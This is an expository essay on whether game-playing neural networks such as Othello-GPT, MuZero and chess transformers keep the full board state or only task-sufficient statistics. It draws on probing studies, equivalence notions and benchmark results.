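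A network can make an error about the position because it never computed the relevant information, because a later layer overwrote it, or because the output failed to use it, and the error alone doesn't show which of these happened. In the network trained on 10 million random games with a built-in board probe, about 95% of the illegal moves that the probe-guided attack provoked were also illegal on the probe's board. The last layer therefore still held the information needed to rule out most of those moves, though the moves alone might have suggested that the network had lost track of the position.

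## Task-sufficient statistics: what a network can leave out

A network can predict legal moves perfectly and still lack part of the board, because some parts of a position don't affect which moves are legal. If a probe fails to find such a part, we can't tell from the network's moves whether the network stores it. It helps to work out in advance which parts of the board a task requires.

### Sufficient and minimal statistics

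Statisticians call a summary of some data a statistic, and a sufficient statistic keeps everything in the data that bears on a given question. Someone who wants to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads needs only the number of heads and the number of tosses, because the order of the results adds nothing. In a game, the data are the history $h$, and the question is whatever the task asks, written $Y$. A summary $T$ is sufficient for $Y$ if

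$$P(Y \mid h) = P(Y \mid T(h)) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

The full history is always sufficient. A minimal sufficient statistic keeps only the information needed to answer the question, so one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient if it never gives two histories with different answers the same value, and it is minimal if it also gives all histories with the same answer the same value.

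In the two-disc example, a network that only has to report whether the discs match needs to store only that one bit. It could also store the whole board and do equally well. A network can therefore drop everything beyond the minimal sufficient statistic without doing worse, but it may still keep some or all of that information.

### The rest of the game or only the next move

For a network that predicts legal moves, there are two ways to choose the question. The stricter one asks about the whole rest of the game. Let $L(h)$ be the set of all legal continuations of a history, of any length. Two histories are equivalent if

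$$L(h) = L(h').$$

Two boards are Myhill-Nerode equivalent, a term named after a theorem about formal languages, if the same sequences of moves are legal from both. A weaker version compares only the moves that are legal now. Vafa, Chang and colleagues call the groups this version produces a "next-token coarsening" of the state.

The two versions differ on the first move of Othello. If Black opens with C4 or D3, the move flips the disc on D4 and leaves White with only one disc, on E5.

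| Black's first move | White's legal replies | Black's legal moves if White replies C3 |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | C3, C5, E3 | C2, D3, E6, F5 |
| D3 | C3, C5, E3 | B3, C4, E6, F5 |

White has the same three replies after both openings, so the one-step version treats the openings as equivalent. The Myhill-Nerode version distinguishes them because C3 followed by C2 is legal after the first opening but not the second.

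Only the stricter groups can be updated one move at a time. If two histories have the same legal continuations and the same move follows both, the longer histories also have the same legal continuations, so the old group and the new move determine the new group. With the one-step groups, someone who knows only that White's legal moves were C3, C5 and E3, and that White played C3, can't tell whether C2 is now legal.

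In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) study a version with probabilities, in which they group histories that give the same probabilities for the entire future into "causal states." One can build these groups by comparing the probabilities for the next observation, then the next two, and so on, splitting a group whenever its histories differ. They prove that causal states predict as well as any summary of the past can, that no equally good summary is simpler, and that no other summary has both properties. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, any other grouping that predicts as well must subdivide the causal states, apart from cases with probability zero.

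Causal states and Myhill-Nerode groups are the same in the random games used to train Othello-GPT, because every legal move is equally likely. They can differ in games between people, because players may prefer different moves in two positions with the same legal continuations.

A network can score very well on next-move tests while merging nearly everything that the stricter version separates. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Colours never affect which moves are legal, so the state is just the heights of the seven columns. With 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the history and always gives each column a probability of one seventh predicts legal moves in more than 99% of states, because a column is rarely full. In one pair of boards they show,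 the shortest continuation that is legal on only one board has four moves, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ continuations of 29 moves are legal on both.

Nearly perfect prediction is therefore weak evidence about the state, but exact prediction is conclusive. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history, it also allows exactly the legal continuations. A continuation is legal if each of its moves is legal in turn, so a model that gets a continuation wrong must also get some next move wrong.

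### Discs that no later move can touch

Some Othello discs don't matter to a legal-move predictor even under the stricter version. One example is a disc whose row, column and both diagonals are full. A move can flip this disc, or use it to outflank others, only if the new disc lands on one of those lines. The lines stay full, so no later move can flip the disc or depend on its colour.

We call such a disc frozen. In the diagram, only A1 and H8 are still empty. A dot marks an empty square, an x marks a disc that shares a line with an empty square, and a dash marks a frozen disc.

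```
     A B C D E F G H
 1   . x x x x x x x
 2   x x - - - - - x
 3   x - x - - - - x
 4   x - - x - - - x
 5   x - - - x - - x
 6   x - - - - x - x
 7   x - - - - - x x
 8   x x x x x x x .
```

Of the 62 discs, 30 are frozen. Suppose two histories lead to this pattern with the same player to move, and the boards differ only in the colour of D3. Every continuation that is legal after one history is then legal after the other, so a legal-move predictor can represent both histories the same way.

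A program that has to report the final score can't leave out the colour of D3, because that colour can turn a 32–32 draw into a 33–31 win. But it needs only the number of frozen discs that are black, not their positions. That number lies between 0 and 30 and takes less than 5 bits to store, while a program that has to draw the board may need 30 bits for the same discs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues use two tasks that fall between these extremes. In "Majority Tiles", the task is to determine whether the board has more black or more white discs, for which the total is enough. In "Board Balance", it is to determine whether Black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, which requires a separate count for each half.

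A disc that can't flip is not necessarily frozen. A corner disc never flips, but it can still be one end of an outflanked line as long as a square on one of its lines is empty, so a legal-move predictor has to keep its colour until those lines are full. The test for frozen discs also misses some colours that a predictor can drop. Once neither player can move, no continuation is legal, so all finished games fall into one Myhill-Nerode group whatever their boards look like.

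Frozen discs occur mostly in the endgame. No disc can be frozen before move 20, which follows from counting the squares on each disc's lines and the four central squares that are full from the start. As a rough estimate, if the empty squares were scattered at random, about one disc in a hundred would be frozen with ten squares empty, one in ten with five, and two in five with two. If a network left out every frozen disc, a probe's accuracy averaged over whole games would therefore fall only slightly. Testing whether a network leaves out these discs requires scoring them separately, late in the game.

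### Which chess fields matter

A chess board array needs several fields besides the pieces. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a network reads the moves of a game and has to output the complete state after each one. The state has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the player to move, castling rights, en passant captures and two counters. It leaves out earlier positions, which are needed to recognise a draw by repetition.

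The table shows how these fields affect legal moves under the rules of the international chess federation, FIDE.

| Field | Legal moves now | Legal continuations | Another use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castling rights | only if castling is possible at once | yes | |
| En passant capture | yes, for one move | yes | |
| Half-move clock (moves since the last capture or pawn move) | only once the game is drawn automatically | yes | claiming a draw after 50 moves by each side |
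| Full-move number | no | no | numbering the moves in a game record |
| Earlier positions | only once the game is drawn automatically | yes | claiming a draw by repetition |

The clock and the earlier positions affect which moves can follow because the game ends automatically after 75 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, or when a position occurs for the fifth time. A predictor trained on games that a program generates without these rules can drop both fields.

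Castling rights in chess show how the two versions of equivalence differ, much as the opening moves of Othello do. Suppose White begins a game with Nf3, Rg1, Rh1 and Ng1, and Black makes the matching moves. The pieces are then back on their original squares with White to move. White has the same 20 legal moves as in a new game, so the one-step version treats the two histories as equivalent. But both kingside rooks have moved, so neither player may castle on that side again. If White now plays Nf3, g3 and Bg2, and Black does not interfere, White could castle kingside in the new game but not in this one.

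The full-move number doesn't affect which moves are legal, but Karvonen's chess networks need it because they have to predict every character of a game record, including the move numbers. The full-move number is also one of the labels in Walker and Lyons's benchmark, where a state counts as wrong if any of its labels is wrong. The information a network needs therefore depends on the format of its data as well as the rules of the game.

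### What a transformer has to carry forward

A network's architecture partly determines which version of equivalence applies to it. A recurrent network computes its vector at each move from only the previous vector and the new move. If its vector is the same after C4 and after D3, its later computations will also be the same whenever the same moves follow, so it will make an error on one of the two boards after White plays C3. To predict every legal move exactly, a recurrent network must separate all Myhill-Nerode groups.

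A transformer, by contrast, does not need to hold the whole state in its vector at any single move, because attention gives it access to all the earlier moves every time it makes a prediction. At the first move, its final vector only has to produce the replies C3, C5 and E3, so it can be the same whether Black opened with C4 or D3. At the second move, the network can read the opening again.

Training may still favour storing more than the next prediction needs. At each layer, attention reads the vectors of earlier moves as they enter that layer. If the first few layers have computed at move 20 who owns D3, later moves can use the result, and training can adjust the vector at move 20 to improve the predictions at those moves. However, a result computed in one layer is available to other moves only from the next layer on.

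The network uses the vector after the last layer only to predict the next move, so the task requires only the one-step version there. The task doesn't require a board in the middle layers, but the network has to get the legal moves from somewhere, and a board is a convenient way to compute them for many moves at once.

A transformer almost never gives two histories exactly the same activations, so "dropping" the colour of a frozen disc can only mean here that no decoder from a stated class can recover that colour from the activations.

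Access to the earlier moves does not make the state easy to reconstruct. Walker and Lyons trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network to output the full chess state. The recurrent networks did much better at about 3 and 8 million parameters. Most of the gap on human games had closed by 18 million, but the architectures still differed on games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths, at the largest size of about 43 million. These networks all had to output every field. A small transformer that only has to predict moves should be more likely to leave out fields it doesn't need.

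### Distinctions that the next token does not require

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep more than the next prediction requires. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can't always tell which state the process is in. The best the observer can do is to keep a belief, a list of probabilities for the hidden states, and update it after every symbol. If $\eta$ is the belief and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting symbol $x$ and moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

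$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit forever. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point and sees 0, 1. The random bit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the symbol after that is always 0. If the observer sees 1, 0 instead, the next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 a quarter of the time. The observer's two possible beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for the symbol after it, like the boards after C4 and D3.

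For the main test, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the true beliefs. Distances between beliefs in the network's activations matched the true distances ($R^2$ of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2$ of 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next symbol alone.

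The fit worked only on the concatenated activations of all layers. No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, and the last layer represented them poorly, which is consistent with the argument that the final vector needs to hold only the next prediction. Probes for a game board can likewise fail at every individual layer if the board state is spread over several. Probing the concatenated layers as well would check for this and takes little extra work.

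The joined vector also makes fitting easier because it gives the linear map more inputs. The paper describes shuffling and cross-validation checks for a network trained on another process, one where the next-symbol predictions preserve the distances between beliefs. For the exclusive-or process, the fit improved as the network's predictions improved during training, which suggests that the larger vector doesn't fully explain the fit. But the researchers ran no interventions, so it isn't known whether the network uses the beliefs to make later predictions.

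Shai and colleagues suggest that networks would keep such distinctions because a difference with no effect on the next symbol may affect a later one. They base this on a result by Shalizi and Crutchfield that applies to recurrent networks, and call its implication for transformers "much less obvious". They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require a linear representation.

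It is unclear how far these results extend to board games, because the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues point out that the beliefs for a board game would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress them. They leave open what it would discard. But their argument gives no reason to keep the colour of a frozen disc, because that colour doesn't affect any later move.

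### Models that only have to predict value

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, have built systems that are free to leave out part of the board. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, which learned to plan without being given the rules. One part of the network turns the observed board into a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and the reward. A third part predicts from each hidden state which move to play and who will win. MuZero plans by searching through sequences of moves in these hidden states. In Go, chess and shogi, it matched the strength of AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules.

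MuZero's training compares only its predicted moves, values and rewards with their targets, so its hidden state doesn't have to correspond to the true position or contain enough information to reconstruct the board. If MuZero learned Othello, its hidden state could leave out the frozen discs when the task is to choose the move that maximises the final margin, since they add the same amount to every outcome. To predict the winner, it would have to include how many frozen discs each player has, but not which discs belong to whom.

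Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model must get right. Let $v$ be a function that gives every position a number, and let $\pi$ be a policy, a rule for choosing moves. One step of planning computes

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = E\left[\,r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right],$$

where $A$ is the move that $\pi$ chooses in position $s$, $r$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next position and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. A model is value equivalent to the real game, for a given set of policies and functions, if it gives the same result as the real game for every policy and function in the set.

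Suppose a model of Othello predicts everything correctly except that it randomly changes the colours of frozen discs after every move. It is value equivalent to the real game for any function that ignores those colours, such as the number of legal moves. If the set of functions also includes Black's lead in discs, the model is no longer value equivalent, because it predicts that lead incorrectly. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains.

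They also compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. On small tasks, including moving through four connected rooms and balancing a pole, the value-equivalent models led to better behaviour, especially when capacity was low. So leaving out irrelevant detail can help when capacity is limited. The paper also argues that MuZero and several other systems apply the principle in practice, but acknowledges that this reading ignores many details.

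State abstraction is similar to merging states. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five kinds of abstraction for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts and collects rewards. It credits *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) with a unified treatment. A strict rule merges two states only if every move has the same value in both. A looser rule requires only that they have the same best move. If the reward in Othello is the final margin, the strict rule separates boards with different numbers of black frozen discs, while the looser rule merges them if they have the same best move.

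### The button labelled "win"

In a post on Othello-GPT, Nanda remarked that the network trained on championship games seemed to have a much worse internal representation of the board than the one trained on random games. Readers argued about how much of the board a network would still represent if it learned to play well. One suggested first training a network on legal moves, then freezing it and training extra layers on top to play well.

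Another commenter expected this to fail in the limit, because an agent that maximises reward has no use for the parts of the board that don't affect it. They imagined a version of Othello in which the agent can press a button labelled "win" on the first turn. An optimal agent would learn to press the button and nothing else. In this game, the minimal sufficient statistic for choosing the best move has only one value, since the agent never needs to distinguish between positions.

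A third participant doubted that this has much bearing on real systems. Researchers usually stop training long before a network reaches an optimum, and the same optimal behaviour can come from different weights, some using a model of the board and others rules of thumb. The commenter with the button agreed that, outside simple problems like Othello, most agents won't converge fully and will keep traces of what they learned earlier, but still expected small, fast networks trained to imitate larger ones to lose much more of it.

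Convergence to optimal behaviour isn't enough for the argument either, because an agent that presses the button and also keeps a perfect board collects the same reward as one that only presses the button. Something else has to favour the smaller model, such as limited space or a penalty on large weights. The championship network also learned to predict human players' moves rather than to maximise reward, so it has to keep whatever helps predict those moves, including the mistaken ones.

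The commenter's other example was the chess endgame database, which plays perfectly and contains no recognisable chess concepts. This shows that perfect play doesn't require human-like concepts. But the user has to supply the complete board for the database to look up its answer, so the example doesn't show that perfect play is possible without the full position.

As the same commenter pointed out, researchers can stop a network from discarding state by making the state part of the training objective. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tests this on MuZero by adding a penalty for failing to reconstruct observations from the hidden state. The learned model became more accurate, which can help planning, but planning's role in MuZero's performance did not fundamentally change.

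## Evidence that networks leave out part of the board

A legal-move predictor can drop the colours of frozen discs without ever making a mistake, but trained networks don't necessarily do so. Several results suggest that networks lack part of the board, though most of these results have other possible explanations, including re-encoding.

### Othello endgames

If Othello-GPT computes legal moves from an internal board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues applied a linear mine/theirs probe to each layer to find the earliest one where all 64 squares were correct. They also applied the network's output matrix to each layer, as if it were the last, to find the earliest one where the $N$ highest-scoring moves were exactly the $N$ legal moves. From about move 30, the predicted moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the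 board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The share of positions in which no layer had a fully correct board also grew.

Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is a strict test. If errors were independent, a probe with 99% accuracy per square would get the whole board right only 53% of the time, and one wrong disc in a far corner would fail the test. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser criteria, requiring either 90% of the squares or only those that make each legal move legal. In the position after C4, C3, the second criterion covers the four empty squares C2, D3, E6 and F5 and all six discs. Late in the game it can leave out most of the discs. Under both criteria, the moves still often came before the board in endgames.

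The second criterion gives the stronger evidence, because a network that found legal moves by checking lines of discs would need the state of every required square and some others. For example, in the same position, F6 is illegal only because B2 is empty, but B2 is not a required square.

However, correct moves also become easier to find without a model of the board as the game goes on. A linear probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy after the attention heads of the first layer. Suppose five squares are empty and four of them are legal moves. A layer that separates only empty from full squares has a one in five chance of ranking the right four highest, and if all five are legal, it always succeeds. The test also records the earliest layer that succeeds, so a layer that succeeds by chance still counts. Nanda and colleagues suggest that in endgames the network may combine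 emptiness with simple cues, such as whether a square lies on the border.

Probe accuracy also falls near the end of games. One proposed explanation is that Othello-GPT doesn't compute the full board because simpler methods already give it the legal moves. Another is that it can't compute the board correctly so late in the game and has learned the simpler methods as a substitute.

Edits to the board still work at this stage, leaving an average of 0.112 errors in the predicted moves instead of 1.988, so the network has not switched entirely to a method that ignores the board. But an edit writes a colour into the activations whether or not the network had computed one. Successful edits therefore show that later layers use the colour, but they don't show whether earlier layers usually get it right, so the result fits both explanations.

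Re-encoding could account for part of the fall in accuracy if Othello-GPT tracks which player is really to move, because a pass reverses the probes' labels. Positions after a pass would add to the boards that the probes never read correctly, but they can't explain the boards that become correct in a later layer than the moves do. In those cases, the earlier layer might already hold the colours in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the colours might be in the vectors of previous moves.

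Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for a second linear encoding of the board. Their probes classified 99.4% of squares correctly after layer 5 (counting from 0). They then removed the directions these probes used and trained new probes on what was left, which scored 33%. They conclude that the board representation is unique. Always answering "empty" would score 47%, so either the 33% weights the three labels equally or the new probes fitted badly. They also did not test for nonlinear codes or score late positions separately. Probes trained only on positions after, say, move 50 would better test for a code specific to the endgame.

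The probes' average accuracy limits how much the network can be leaving out. Suppose Othello-GPT dropped the colour of every frozen disc, and a probe got those colours right only half the time. If the empty squares were scattered at random, this would lower the probe's accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, averaged over moves 1 to 59. That figure is a rough estimate and does not come from any of the papers. The best linear probe of Nanda and colleagues gets only 0.4% of squares wrong in total. If their average includes the last few moves, where most frozen discs occur, then either the network keeps most of the colours it could drop, or the probe can infer them from neighbouring discs.

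The late errors also seem to make the network's move predictions worse. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. It rises with the move number and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The network's top choice can still be legal, but the probability it gives to illegal moves adds at least 0.07 nats to the training loss at that move. Spread over a whole game, this is only about 0.001 nats per move, so training puts little pressure on the network to fix it. The total doesn't show the cause, which could be a wrong disc, a wrong inference about whose turn it is, or a failure to apply the rules to a correct board.

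### Local rules and the errors they predict

Studies of individual neurons in Othello-GPT suggest how it can compute legal moves before it has computed the board. A 2024 project to reverse-engineer the network concluded that it computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a few squares. For example, when the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, a rule in the first two layers shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" (the opponent's). This is correct if the move outflanked the discs along that row.

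The rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not who owns the discs. If A4 was legal because of another line, B4 and C4 may still belong to the player to move, in which case the rule gets their colours wrong. When this happened, the network took more layers to reach the correct colours. The project did not rule out that Othello-GPT also has a single compact method for computing the board.

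If the network computes the board mostly with local rules, the wrong discs should lie along lines through recent moves, in arrangements where a rule applies but the discs didn't flip. The squares affected would vary from game to game. Errors should be especially common in the endgame, because when almost every square is full, a condition such as "B4 and C4 are occupied" is nearly always true and hardly helps determine which discs flipped. This would favour the explanation that the network can't compute the late board correctly over the explanation that it doesn't need to. The prediction would be easy to test by comparing the probes' errors with the positions where known rules give the wrong result.

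In an error of this kind, the network has computed the wrong colour for the disc, so re-encoding would not explain it. New labels wouldn't correct the colour, and a stronger probe could correct it only by computing the flips itself from the moves.

The same project found neurons that respond mainly to the move number. Edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game, so these neurons could improve the predicted moves without any information about colours. The project also found neurons in the later layers that detect arrangements of discs that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, each a line from an empty square across opposing discs to one of the player's own. For about three quarters of them, it found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects, almost without error, either that arrangement alone or a group that includes it and others allowing the same move.

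Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from a sequence of up to four yes/no questions, such as whether E2 is "mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

To test what the neurons do, Singh and colleagues chose two arrangements for each square that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They then switched off the neurons that respond to one of them, the targeted arrangement. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when it was legal through the targeted arrangement and 0.031 when it was legal through the other. The contrast was larger for severe drops. Outside the central 4×4 squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of targeted cases, compared with 0.8% of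 the others. But more than nine in ten targeted moves stayed above that threshold, and accuracy on legal moves over all squares was still 99.4%. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting these moves that their method misses.

A fault in one of these neurons would affect different squares from a fault in a rule about flips. The network could represent the colour of every disc correctly and still wrongly treat the empty square at the end of a line as an illegal move. A missing legal move is therefore poor evidence of a missing disc. Such faults are plausible for moves that depend on long lines, since a move that outflanks three discs in a row depends on five squares. A tree with four questions can't fully describe a neuron that checks all five, so the results don't show how well the network handles these moves.

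### Boards that fine-tuned networks treat alike

Vafa and colleagues use an inductive bias probe to look for missing distinctions without reading the activations. They fine-tune a network (train it a little further on a new task) and examine how it generalises. For each task, they randomly label every board 0 or 1, and all histories that lead to the same board share its label. They train the network on 100 labelled examples and then test its predictions on other histories. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same pretrained network each time.

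Write $\hat m(h)$ for the label the fine-tuned network predicts after history $h$, and $b(h)$ for the board. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(h) = \hat m(h') \mid b(h) = b(h')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(h) = \hat m(h') \mid b(h) \neq b(h')\big).$$

R-IB is high if histories with the same board get the same label, and D-IB is high if histories with different boards often get different labels. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. The last two columns of the table split D-IB by whether the two boards have the same legal next moves.

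| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
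| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All the networks except the transformer are recurrent. After training on Othello moves, all five ranked a legal move first more than 99% of the time.

Only D-IB is relevant to whether a network leaves out part of the board. A low R-IB means that the predictions depend on extra information, the order of the moves, as well as on the board. D-IB fell in every network after training on moves, so the trained networks gave different boards the same label more often than the untrained ones did. They did this most with boards that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to group boards by their legal moves instead of by their discs.

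The transformer only partly groups boards by their legal moves. Its D-IB is 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones, whereas a network that kept only the legal moves should have values near 0 and 1. Boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, which could lead any network to treat them alike. The comparison doesn't include untrained networks, which would show how large that effect is.

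Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board. Its boards often contained wrong discs, but the legal moves on these boards frequently matched those on the true board. The researchers describe this as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate the next moves. It is the study's most direct evidence that a network keeps only what its task needs. A useful baseline would be how often the legal moves stay the same when the same number of randomly chosen discs are wrong.

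Relabelling the discs can't change either measure, but changing how the network stores the board can, because a network learns some functions more easily than others during a short period of fine-tuning. A network with a perfect linear record of every disc could quickly learn a rule such as "label 1 if C3 is mine", but labels assigned to boards at random follow no such rule. After 100 examples, the network would probably give the same label to boards that differ in only one or two discs, so its D-IB would be low even though it still records every disc.

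The main objection to the test is therefore that it measures what a network can easily reuse, not what its activations contain. The study's own results support this. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 10 examples instead of 100, its D-IB was 0.363, and with 500 examples it was 0.853. The pretrained network was the same in each case, so the low score with few examples can't mean that it lacked the information. (R-IB went the other way, from 0.862 with 10 examples to 0.578 with 500.)

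Pretraining on moves also helped the networks learn two other facts about the board, which legal moves alone don't determine. The pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy at deciding which colour has more discs, and the untrained one reached 75.4%. At comparing Black's discs in the top and bottom halves, they reached 96.5% and 85.5%.

Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on new tasks. They compute the ratio of R-IB to 1 − D-IB and report its correlation with accuracy on three such tasks, but omit the sign. Recalculating the correlations from their tables gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 across the ten networks. Networks with better ratios therefore tended to do worse on the new tasks, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The untrained RNN has a far higher ratio than the others and strongly affects the correlations, but they are negative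 without it too.

The test also covers a narrow range of positions. Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings, each a reordering of the same ten moves, so that networks could not succeed just by recognising which moves had occurred. The results provide no evidence about endgames, where Othello-GPT's probes do worst.

### Chess networks trained to report the position

A move predictor may leave out part of the board because it can't compute it or because it has no reason to, and it is hard to tell which. Training a network to output the board rules out the second explanation. Walker and Lyons trained their chess networks this way on 10 million human games. On 10,000 new human games, their largest networks got every label right in at least 99.95% of positions. The table shows their results on games of random legal moves. A position counts as correct only if every label in the group is right.

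| Network | All 64 squares | Castling, en passant and turn | Both move counters | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.3% | 97.5% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 85.0% | 98.3% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 92.1% | 99.3% | 87.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.4% | 99.9% | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Part of the difference in accuracy between random and human games comes from length, since the random games last 328 half-moves (turns by one player) on average and the human ones 69. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones, the recurrent networks SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet got between 96.6% and 99.0% of complete positions right. The remaining errors must come from the unfamiliar positions rather than from long games.

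Walker and Lyons combine castling rights, en passant captures and the player to move into one score, so their results don't show how well the networks track castling or en passant separately. The scores of 97.5% and above are also less impressive than they look, because deep into a random game both sides have usually lost their castling rights and an en passant capture is rarely available. A network that always reported no castling rights and no en passant capture, and alternated the turn, would probably do well. Scoring only positions where a player can still castle would be a more demanding test.

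Gated DeltaNet may keep an accurate move count internally but be unable to output it. It got 86.8% of complete positions right between half-moves 160 and 180, but only 13.2% between 240 and 260. In the later range it still got 98.6% of the individual labels right, which leaves about one wrong label out of 75 per position. The wrong label is probably often the full-move number. The output step picks this number from a list of separate classes, and few human games last 120 full moves, so the network had little training on the classes for high numbers. A probe trained on long games could test whether the network still keeps the count internally.

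Re-encoding is a less likely explanation for the wrong squares because the network and its output step learned together, so training could adjust how the network stores the pieces to suit the output. The squares also use the same 13 labels in long games as in short ones, so unfamiliar numbers aren't a problem here. An earlier layer might still hold a piece that the output gets wrong.

These results show that computing the exact position can be difficult even for a network trained only to do that, but they don't show what a chess network stores when it only has to predict moves. Size matters too, as a transformer with about 3 million parameters got only 26.7% of complete positions right on human games. Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks are a closer comparison. Probes read the board less accurately from the networks trained on moves alone than from those also trained to predict the board.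 Some of that gap may come from the absolute colour labels, but it suggests that training on move prediction alone isn't enough to make a network keep a complete, easily readable board.

The same comparison would help explain Othello-GPT's errors in endgames. A researcher could train a network with the same architecture to output the board, then check its errors after move 50. If it made the same errors, the board would be hard for such a network to compute. If it made hardly any, Othello-GPT's errors would more likely come from a training task that doesn't require the full board.

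### Harmless, harmful and undecided

An omission is harmless if it never makes the network worse at its own task. No experiment has yet demonstrated a harmless omission disc by disc. The Mamba boards with wrong discs but correct legal moves come closest, because those errors do no harm on the next move. But a Mamba network can't return to earlier moves, so if it had lost the colour of a disc that isn't frozen, it would risk an illegal move later. Its top choice is legal 99.9% of the time, so some of the colours that were wrong in its output were probably in its activations, and fine-tuning failed to extract them.

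Errors about squares in random chess games are harmful because the networks' task is to report what is on those squares. Errors from Othello-GPT's local rules are harmful when no later layer corrects them and the misread disc affects whether a move is legal. These harmful errors must be rare, since the network's top-ranked move is seldom illegal.

The evidence from late Othello boards is inconclusive. The probability on illegal moves suggests that something goes wrong near the end of the game, but nobody has yet matched the discs whose colours are wrong to the illegal moves. The omission is harmless if the errors fall mainly on frozen discs, but harmful if they fall on discs next to the last empty squares and the illegal moves would be legal with the wrong colours. The evidence from boards that networks merge after fine-tuning is also inconclusive, because the same network separates many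 more of them when it gets more examples.
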